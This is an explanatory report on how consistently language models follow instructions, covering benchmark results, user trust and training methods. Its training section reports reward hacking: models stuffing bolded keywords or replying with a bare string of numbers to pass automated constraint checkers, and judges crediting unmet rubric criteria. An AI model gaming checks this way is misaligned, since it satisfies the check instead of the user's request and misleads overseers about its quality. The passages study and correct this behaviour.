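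Gemini 4 Carbon's results cluster mostly within repeated tries at the same prompt, and only a little across the different prompts in a family. If each try had an independent 95.6 percent chance of passing, the model would pass all 16 tries in 49 percent of families. It actually passed all four tries at a prompt 93.8 percent of the time. If results on the four prompts in a family were unrelated, it would pass all 16 tries in 77 percent of families. The actual figure was 80.5 percent.

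For the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the prompt families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. The models failed 78 of 108 tries at that prompt, compared with 11 failed tries at the other three combined.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9 percent of prompts at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent on all four. Almost every prompt either always worked or always failed, so someone who gets a wrong answer would gain little by sending the same prompt again. For GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, the two figures differed by more than 24 percentage points, so random variation between tries is a serious problem for that model.

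The researchers deliberately filled the benchmark with prompts that models had failed. They included an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one model in a panel of seven did the same. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target those models directly. It did affect older models such as GPT-5.5, which scored 51.7 percent on family pass^4. Because GPT-5.5 was on the panel, comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra would exaggerate the progress between them.

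People made mistakes on these tasks too. Four people tried each original prompt without a calculator or other tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of them answered correctly. On the prompts they kept, people's answers were right 90.8 percent of the time, lower than the best models' score on a single try. Nobody asked these people to repeat a task, so the study can't show whether they would be more consistent than the models.

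### Constraints compared with vision

In this benchmark, 58 percent of the prompts included images, and errors in reading images made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Most of these errors were misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The 73 percent figure is approximate because a language model classified the errors, though a second model's classification gave 72 percent. Most of the wrong answers are therefore poor evidence about whether a model follows written instructions.

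The category closest to instruction following is constraint satisfaction, which has 13 families of text-only prompts with strict prohibitions or format rules that go against what the model would naturally write. Kelly and colleagues score it only as part of a group of 40 families that also covers arithmetic, sorting and editing text. When all 16 tries had to succeed, the best five models averaged 96.4 percent on that group and 78.6 percent on vision.

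The best five models scored 96.4 percent over 40 families, so they lost the equivalent of about one and a half families. Even if all of that loss fell on the 13 constraint families, they would still average about 89 percent on them. That is much better than they do on long lists of constraints, but each of these prompts tests only one simple skill.

The result depends heavily on how much the models reason. Averaged over the 18 models, raising the reasoning effort from low to the highest setting tested improved family pass^4 by 28.5 points on constraint satisfaction but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. On the wider group of 40 families, lowering the effort from the highest setting to low reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 98.3 to 57.2 percent, but the older GPT-6 Astra's only from 92.5 to 91.7 percent. A company that lowers the default effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, may therefore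 make one model much less reliable at following simple rules and hardly affect another.

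## How people judge an inconsistent model, and what happens to their trust

A user who calls a model capricious is comparing its behaviour with what they expected. People often form these expectations from a few exchanges, as they do with one another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. People may assume that this friend is also good at constructing sentences, without ever having asked. The same habit can mislead them about language models, whose strengths and weaknesses don't always go together as they would in a person.

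### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this habit the human generalization function and measured it in a survey. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey named no particular model. It produced 18,972 of these comparisons, using questions from 79 tasks, of which 57 came from MMLU and the rest from a set of problems chosen to be hard for language models.

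For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate after seeing one answer, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs more likely to change people's estimates.

People revised their estimates in fairly predictable ways. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could often predict from the text of two questions whether a person would change their mind. Given one pair of questions that had led to a revision and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly 81 percent of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the model being judged had answered correctly did so 60 percent of the time.

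Mistakes had more influence than successes. On average, BERT predicted a 46 percent chance that people would revise their opinion after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would probably affect people's opinion of a model's ability in chemistry, but that a correct answer would hardly affect it.

These expectations matter because people choose what to use a model for. A benchmark measures performance on a fixed mix of questions, while a user's experience depends on the mix they choose:

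$$\text{benchmark score} = \sum_x p(x)\,t(x), \qquad \text{score in use} = \sum_x h(x)\,t(x)$$

Here $t(x)$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $p(x)$ is the question's share of the benchmark, and $h(x)$ is its share of what people ask the model. Unlike $p(x)$, $h(x)$ can depend on what people have already seen the model do.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a more capable model less reliable in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user soon learns the limits of the arithmetic model, gives it only arithmetic and always gets the right answer. But after seeing the calculus model solve a hard problem, the user trusts it with all their mathematics. If their questions are divided equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers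 will be wrong.

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight of them with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. For each question, they calculated

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the person's confidence that the model will be right, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to wrong answers. They then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. An $\alpha$ of 1 represents someone who uses a model whenever they are more than 50 percent confident in it, and an $\alpha$ of 99 represents someone who needs to be 99 percent confident. These are the results for four models:

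| Model | 50% needed | 90% needed | 95% needed | 99% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and last when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

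The evidence for that reversal is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B in the last column is only 0.013, and it is based on BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions rather than on people's actual decisions. With $\alpha$ at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, however many there were, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score. All eight models scored near 0.38, which means that people's predicted confidence averaged a little over 60 percent on those questions. The safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating the mistakes of the most capable model than those of the weakest.

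In one case from the survey, people saw Llama 2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a football match and became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical problem, which it then got wrong. In another, it answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two scenarios described a clear moral wrong.

All the models in this study date from 2023 or earlier. Vafa and colleagues expected people's assumptions to change with experience and recommended collecting data on them repeatedly. Their questions all had a single correct answer, so the study covers expectations about accuracy, not compliance with instructions.

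### Errors on easy tasks, and errors that people accept

People also expect a model that can do a hard task to be able to do an easier version of it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (a different team from the one that built IFEval) tested this expectation in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They call a model reliable, from a user's point of view, if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and work around.

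Their example is addition. Early language models failed at sums such as 20 + 183, so people didn't use them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people began to rely on them. A user might then ask one to "Add 3913 and 92" and get a wrong answer, but get the right one after typing "3913 + 92 =" or simply trying again. The later model is far better at addition, but its failures are harder to predict.

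The study covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition problems, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a conference timetable. Each task came in 15 natural wordings. People said how difficult the tasks seemed, and in a separate survey people judged whether the models' answers were correct.

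Models did worse on tasks that people considered harder, so human intuition was a useful guide on average. But almost no tasks were easy enough for users to assume that the model would be right. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy even on the easiest tasks. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

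The way models failed also changed. Older base models often produced text that didn't answer the question at all, which made the failure obvious. Later instruction-tuned models nearly always answered, and more of their failures were plausible but wrong. They were not much more likely to decline harder questions, so a confident reply gave the user little information about how hard the question was.

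Participants often accepted the models' wrong answers, even on tasks they recognised as difficult. They checked answers reasonably well only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can verify the answer quickly. Most participants weren't experts, and specialists would presumably have caught more errors in their own fields.

The newer models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording. "Less reliable" in the study's title means only that their remaining errors were harder to predict and notice.

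The study included no reasoning models. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was, because the researchers picked them individually.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a more systematic check, which removed mislabelled and ambiguous questions from simple benchmarks and confirmed every remaining error by hand. Faulty questions explained most of the apparent errors on most of the benchmarks. On one, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after the cleaning, though on another it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

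The best models of late 2026 seldom fail on easy prompts, as their results on Humanity's First Exam showed, but the remaining failures are no easier to notice, because a person who has seen fifty correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### Why steady averages can look like whim

A user sees only the results of their own requests, while a developer may see the results of millions. Suppose a model complies with 95 percent of requests, with each result independent of the others, and 100 people send it 20 requests each. About 36 of them will see no failures, 38 will see one and 26 will see two or more. They could disagree about how good the model is, although they all used the same one and its failure rate never changed.

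Real failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, which makes users' experiences differ even more. Someone whose regular request is difficult for the model will see it fail constantly, while a colleague with a slightly different request may never have a problem.

Rewording can likewise change individual results even when a model's average stays level. For compliance with word limits, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports that Qwen3-32B passed 83.1 percent of requests in their original form, but passed all ten related versions in only 40.0 percent of cases. GPT-5's figures were 96.0 and 88.0 percent. A user who phrases a request differently each time will run into some of these failures and have no way of knowing which words caused them.

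*Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models as tools for automating medical assessment, found an extreme form of this. It ran twelve models three times each, and several made no mistakes in the runs they completed but failed other runs entirely. Someone who tried such a model once would have called it excellent or useless, depending on the run. A test with a single run would have ranked some of these models among the best.

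A model whose behaviour follows a pattern can seem capricious to a user who sees only a few results and can't tell what sets the failures apart. If people also revise their opinions more readily after a mistake than after a success, as BERT's predictions suggest, a few odd failures could affect a user's impression more than their number justifies.

### Whether people think the model has moods

The word "capricious" normally describes a person with changeable moods, but few people seem to believe that language models have moods. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to rate how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.60 for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, but only 1.75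 for a group the researchers called emotional, which included having intentions, beliefs and free will.

Some participants had first watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the average for the emotional group to 2.15, still near the bottom of the scale, compared with 1.62 among everyone else. It didn't increase trust in the models' output, which its viewers rated at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among those who had watched the tool video.

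These ratings, from November 2024, measure what people believe about language models in general, not how they react when a model follows an instruction one day and fails to follow it the next. People may also call a model lazy or stubborn without believing it, as they do with cars and printers.

The closest evidence on inconsistency itself comes from *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, in which 19 people compared a single answer with sets of ten. Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on how human the model seemed to them. One participant called the differing answers "very lifelike", and another dismissed the output as "word salad". A third pointed out that people also vary their wording when they have to answer the same question ten times. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but nothing in the study suggests that inconsistency makes users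 believe the model has moods.

### Predictability and calibrated trust

In an influential 2004 account of trust in machines, Lee and See argued that trust should match what a system can do. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) summarise the three possibilities in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's real performance. Overtrust leads people to accept errors, and undertrust leads them to pass up useful help.

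Users need a model to be predictable to calibrate their trust in it, because most of them can't inspect it and have to judge it by its past behaviour. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high is easy to use, since the cook can subtract 20. A scale whose error changes with every weighing is much harder to use, even if the errors average out to zero. Similarly, users of a model that never kept to a word limit would learn to shorten the text themselves. A model that keeps to the limit four times out of five follows the instruction more often, but its users have to check every reply.

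Trust also has several parts, and inconsistency may not affect them equally. The questionnaire in the stochasticity study measures how well people think they understand a system, how competent and reliable they consider it, how attached they are to it, and how much faith they have in it. A user could reasonably consider a model highly competent but unreliable.

Reliance differs from trust because it means acting on the output. People may rely on a model they don't much trust when the stakes are low, or trust one and still check its work. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by whether people adopt the model's answer, so a result about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

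### Contradictions within one answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 16 people using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Inconsistency was one thing that made participants suspicious. When ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, one participant questioned it over three more rounds and reached the right conclusion.

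The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people in August 2024. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose answers the researchers had prepared. They didn't tell participants that Theta was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half.

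Participants agreed with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 percent when it contradicted itself. Their accuracy rose from 16.7 to 30.3 percent with contradictory explanations. The contradictions helped people avoid some errors, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, which appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions could have made people doubt the answers.

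Chen and colleagues removed this weakness in a second experiment, which they ran in August 2025 with 604 new participants. They used the same kind of task but wrote consistent and contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers, then assigned them to questions at random. These are the rates at which people agreed with Theta in the two experiments, in percent:

| Experiment | Consistent explanation | Contradictory explanation |
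|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, wrong answers only | 83.3 | 69.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, right and wrong answers | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, after the video on machines | 87.3 | 57.1 |

The drop of almost 23 points is good evidence that visible contradictions reduce reliance. The last row also suggests that people are more alert to contradictions when they have just heard a language model described as a machine. The videos did not significantly change reliance overall.

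Relying less on an inconsistent model doesn't necessarily help people. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a contradictory answer was just as likely to be right as a consistent one, so people gained nothing by using contradictions as a guide. Participants responded to consistency but couldn't usefully distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They agreed with Theta 70.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.7 percent when it was wrong, probably because the questions were chosen for their surprising answers.

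Contradictions may be a better guide in ordinary use. In Kim and colleagues' materials, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for correct answers did. The sample is small, and the researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, but a model is probably more likely to contradict itself when it defends a false claim than a true one.

Both experiments put the contradiction inside a single short text, where a careful reader could find it, but the inconsistency that users complain about usually appears across separate requests. Someone who asks a question once gets one fluent answer and has nothing to compare it with.

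### Ten answers to the same question

The stochasticity study did show people that kind of variation. Its 19 participants, all from one university and mostly studying computer science, each considered one question. In an order that varied between participants, they saw one answer from GPT-4, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. After each, they filled in questionnaires on trust, mental effort and how human the system seemed.

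The researchers found no significant difference in trust between one answer and ten. But only four or five people considered each question, and the interviews suggest that some became more trusting and others less, so the average could easily hide real effects in both directions.

People interpreted the variation differently depending on the question. On a logic puzzle with one correct solution, differing answers made several participants doubt that the model could reason. On the question of who invented the light bulb, one participant took the differences as a sign of breadth and concluded that the model was "really knowledgeable". Participants also welcomed variety more in advice on work-life balance. One trusted the ten answers more than a single one because there was always something in them to agree with.

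Agreement between answers reassured people. A participant who kept getting the same main point about the densities of Jupiter and Saturn was ready to accept it without checking Google. That can be reasonable, but going by the majority would have given the wrong answer to the logic puzzle. The puzzle asks which of three women has an elder brother, and it rules out Keira by saying she is the oldest child in her family. Yet eight of the ten answers that the study reproduces began by naming her. Two of those eight then gave reasoning that led to Clarissa, the right answer, without correcting the opening claim.

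A model can be consistent because it has learned the right answer or because it makes the same mistake every time. Repeating a question helps a user find out how much the answers vary, but not which answer is true.

### Confidence that was too high to begin with

Whether a fall in trust does harm depends on how much people trusted the model at first. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this with 301 participants. Steyvers described the problem as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025).

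The participants read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from its token probabilities. They call the difference between the participants' confidence and the model's confidence the calibration gap. A separate measure, the discrimination gap, compares how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

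People overestimated the accuracy of the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps shrank when the researchers changed the opening words of the explanations to match the models' confidence, expressing doubt where the models' probabilities were low. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the models' usual wording left out.

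The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, including many difficult ones, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of the selected questions correctly. A participant who expected the performance they were used to would have been too optimistic about these questions, even if their general view of language models was fair. That objection doesn't apply to the effect of length, because longer explanations raised participants' confidence without a matching rise in accuracy.

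Seeing a model's answers vary can correct some of this overconfidence. But calibrated trust also requires people to know which answers to doubt, and a general loss of confidence doesn't help with that. A user who stops believing anything a model writes now trusts it too little.

### Trust and use outside the laboratory

In everyday use, trust and reliance can change independently. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a language model, and used ChatGPT as their example. Of the participants who used language models, 49 percent said such errors had not changed their trust, 20 percent said their trust had fallen slightly, and 31 percent said it had fallen a lot.

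Some of that loss came from the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. At least two participants seem to have lost trust only when they read it. One wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now made them feel insecure. The figures therefore combine reactions to people's own experience with reactions to the survey's example.

Users who lost trust in language models seldom stopped using them. Roughly half of the users reported some loss of trust, but about 79 percent of the whole sample used language models at least once a week. Some participants went back to search engines for factual questions. Others carried on more cautiously, including one who said, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less."

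Many participants adjusted their trust to the task. One said they would accept an answer completely if errors didn't matter, but put their trust at 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. Thirty-eight percent of participants said they always verified the output, 51 percent said they did so depending on the situation, and 11 percent said they never did. This is roughly how calibrated trust should look, if people really behave as they describe.

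People may not check a model's output as often as they say they do. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. People can thus report lower trust in a survey and still rely heavily on a model, especially when checking would take longer than the task itself.

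About 9 percent of the survey's participants also described emotional reactions to hallucinations, including annoyance, concern and irony. The survey didn't examine whether an unpredictable model is more annoying than one that fails consistently, which the complaint about capriciousness implies.

### Failed instructions compared with factual errors

Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual errors. The studies by Vafa, Kim, Chen, Steyvers and their respective colleagues all used questions with known answers, and Ryser and colleagues asked about false statements. None measured how trust changes when a model gives correct information but ignores a length limit or a required format.

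A few results come closer to showing how people judge inconsistent instruction following. The practical tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study included instructions such as putting the answer in double quotation marks and adding no explanation, and people couldn't be relied on to catch the errors in these tasks. In the stochasticity study, the request for advice came from a senior engineer at a technology company, and participants noticed that the answers didn't use those details. Their ratings of the model's ability to use information also differed from those of participants who had the logic puzzle, but the difference may be chance, because the researchers ran many such comparisons on very few people.

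Following an instruction doesn't always please people. The same request ended with "Be concise", and one participant complained that the answers were vague and shorter than they would have liked. This may be because the participant hadn't written the prompt, but users who write their own prompts can also discover that they wanted something other than what they asked for.

Failures to follow instructions probably affect trust differently from factual errors, because they are often easier to see. A reader needs no medical knowledge to notice that a medical summary is one paragraph instead of the three bullet points they asked for. People in the experiments reacted more to visible contradictions than to errors they couldn't detect, so an obvious failure to follow instructions might well lower trust more than a hidden factual error that does greater harm, though none of these experiments tested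 that directly.

The effect on reliance could be smaller. Someone who gets a summary of 130 words instead of 100 can cut it or ask again, and still use the content. They may simply stop expecting the model to keep to a limit.

A user might also take a missed word limit as a sign that the facts are wrong. Carelessness about instructions often suggests carelessness about content in a person, but it is much weaker evidence in a language model, which can give the right answer in the wrong form. Trusting a reply because it meets every length and format requirement is at least as risky, since the reply can still be false.

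## What makes instruction following more consistent

Developers can make a model follow instructions more consistently by training it differently, restricting what it can generate or checking its responses before anyone sees them. Companies can also change how they run a product, and users can change how they write and test prompts.

Training can make a model much more consistent without making it bigger. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Llama 3.1 70B passed all ten related versions of a request in 57.1 percent of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, did so in 71.0 percent.

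### Training on constraints that a program can check

Unlike InstructGPT's reward model, a checker can reward compliance directly. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took ordinary instructions from a public dataset and added one or more constraints to each, avoiding combinations that contradicted each other. The model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and checkers tested them all. The reward for a response $y$ was

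$$r(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i(y)$$

where $c_i(y)$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that constraint. The training algorithm then compared each response with the others to the same prompt:

$$\text{advantage}_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of 16 responses to a request for eight words have the right length and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so the four successes have an advantage of about 1.73 and the 12 failures about −0.58. If all 16 had failed, all the advantages would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

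The method therefore needs a model that already complies some of the time. *VerIF* (2025) reports that this is common. For the two models tested on IFEval, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries was over 20 percent higher than the chance of success in one.

To find out whether the skill carries over to new constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that don't appear in the training data. One requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were strong models at the time, scored below 50 percent. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, in percent:

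| Test | Before | Checker reward only | Checker and quality rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (unseen constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The gain on unseen constraints was large but uneven. Compliance with rules about individual words rose from 7.0 to 48.1 percent, but with counting rules only from 45.3 to 53.1 percent. Variety in the training data helped. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though no test prompt had more than three. But models did worse when the training constraints used a different range of numbers from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test.

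General quality fell because the checker doesn't test whether a response answers the request. One training prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, and also required certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model filled its response with repeated keywords in bold.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward. A response that met a constraint earned an extra point if a general reward model also scored it highly, and lost half a point if not. As the last column shows, this restored most of the quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints.

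*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) reports the same kind of failure in leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation. When the researchers also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check.

They also trained small models in five set-ups. Training with checkers raised average compliance on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93 percent but lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. Their remedy measures how natural a response would be if the user had made the request $x$ without the constraints:

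$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the probabilities come from the model before this training. A string of five numbers is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so it gets a low value. Rewarding high values alone failed, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. One model's average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

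Yoon and colleagues therefore set a range, from the value of the original model's response to the request with its constraints up to the value of its response without them. A response within the range gets a bonus if it meets at least one constraint, and one above the range gets no bonus. Compliance rose to 34.64 percent and quality stayed at 4.59, so this method kept about 43 percent of the original gain in compliance without the loss of quality.

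Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because the judge compared each response with the request alone, and a recipe that never repeats a word is bound to be worse.

### Rubrics for requirements that no program can check

A rubric is a list of criteria for one request. Another language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, so a rubric can cover requirements such as tone or relevance.

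In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested rubrics as a training reward. Experts wrote 1,000 requests, mostly for business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these, rewarding it for the share of criteria it met. On the remaining requests, that share rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9 percent.

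The improvement carried over to two tests by other teams. On one, the score for keeping to an instruction later in a conversation rose from 23.6 to 45.7 percent, although the training requests were all single messages. These results come from one training run, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in them.

Most responses may still miss at least one criterion after such training. In a smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

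Rubric training may also reduce variation between tries. Mehta and colleagues report that after GLM 4.6 was trained on simulated office tasks, its single-try success rate on a separate test of software tool use rose from 18.8 to 25.6 percent. The share of tasks it completed in all three tries rose more, from 9.3 to 17.6 percent.

The judge is the weak point. Mehta and colleagues' experts had to rewrite a criterion about avoiding alliteration because the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports a more serious problem with medical rubrics. A patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ by region, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

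Fan and Yoon tested how often language model judges give credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet. They took 1,000 responses and had GPT-5.5 delete the part of each that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o mini still gave credit for 82.0 percent of the criteria it had previously marked as met, and GPT-5.4 mini for 69.8 percent. A model trained with such a judge can earn more reward while getting worse, and stronger judges confirmed that this had happened to Qwen3-8B.

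In Fan and Yoon's method, the judge rates separately whether the response satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and only the lowest rating counts. Together with other training changes, this raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary rubric training. Mehta and colleagues also used a small judge, GPT-5 mini, but a weak judge in training can't easily explain their gains on outside tests, because those tests used other judges.

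### Training for the same behaviour across wordings

A model can earn high rewards in training and still depend on the wording it trained with. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that small models' success rates in a text-based simulation of household tasks fell by 21 to 52 percent of their original level when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. The best of the 1.5-billion-parameter models lost 41.9 percent and fell behind one it had beaten on the original wording.

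Consistency training tries to remove this dependence directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines it as training that encourages similar outputs for related inputs without needing labelled correct outputs. For two wordings $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same request, it reduces the average of

$$d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $d$ measures the difference between the two outputs. A model can reduce this by giving the right answer to both wordings or the same wrong answer to both.

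Rewarding models during training for giving the same answer to different versions of a question has so far had small effects. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), such a reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency from 80.6 to 83.1 percent when the order of the options changed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an effect on reworded logic problems no larger than the 1.3 to 2.8 point difference between two training runs that differed only in their random starting points.

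The simplest alternative is to train on many wordings of each instruction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, compared this with several other methods on four models. Mixing the wordings gave the highest accuracy overall but didn't reliably make the answers more stable.

Sadrieh traced part of the problem to the way training combines different wordings of an instruction. For 57 percent of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings of the same instruction pushed the parameter in opposite directions, so averaging the changes cancelled some of them out. Sadrieh's methods pick the stronger direction for each parameter and ignore changes in the other. They nearly halved the variation between wordings for the two smallest models, but the advantage disappeared for the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh had trained only a small set of added parameters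 in the larger models, so the cause could be either model size or the training method.

Sadrieh also examined six questions whose wording had mattered a great deal. After the new training, Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer to four of them under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Structured output guarantees a format without changing the model. A developer supplies a formal description of the format, and before the model picks each token, the software blocks every token that would break it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule. If $M$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probabilities are

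$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in M} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in M \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example about kidney failure, the prompt asked for only a letter, but the model was most likely to start with "The". Blocking everything except the four letters changes the probabilities as follows:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0 |
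| Based | 0.14 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| A | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The reply will now always be a letter, but with random sampling it will be the wrong letter 47 percent of the time. The model might have answered correctly more often if the software still allowed it to reply in a sentence.

Blocking also works one token at a time, without checking whether a good ending is still possible. The first attempt at an eight-word explanation was "Kidney failure raised the patient's blood potassium, which slowed the heart." Software that ended the reply after eight words would leave only "Kidney failure raised the patient's blood potassium, which".

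Verma measured the difference between valid and correct output on tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced valid calls every time, and blocking invalid tokens didn't improve their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, blocking them raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5.

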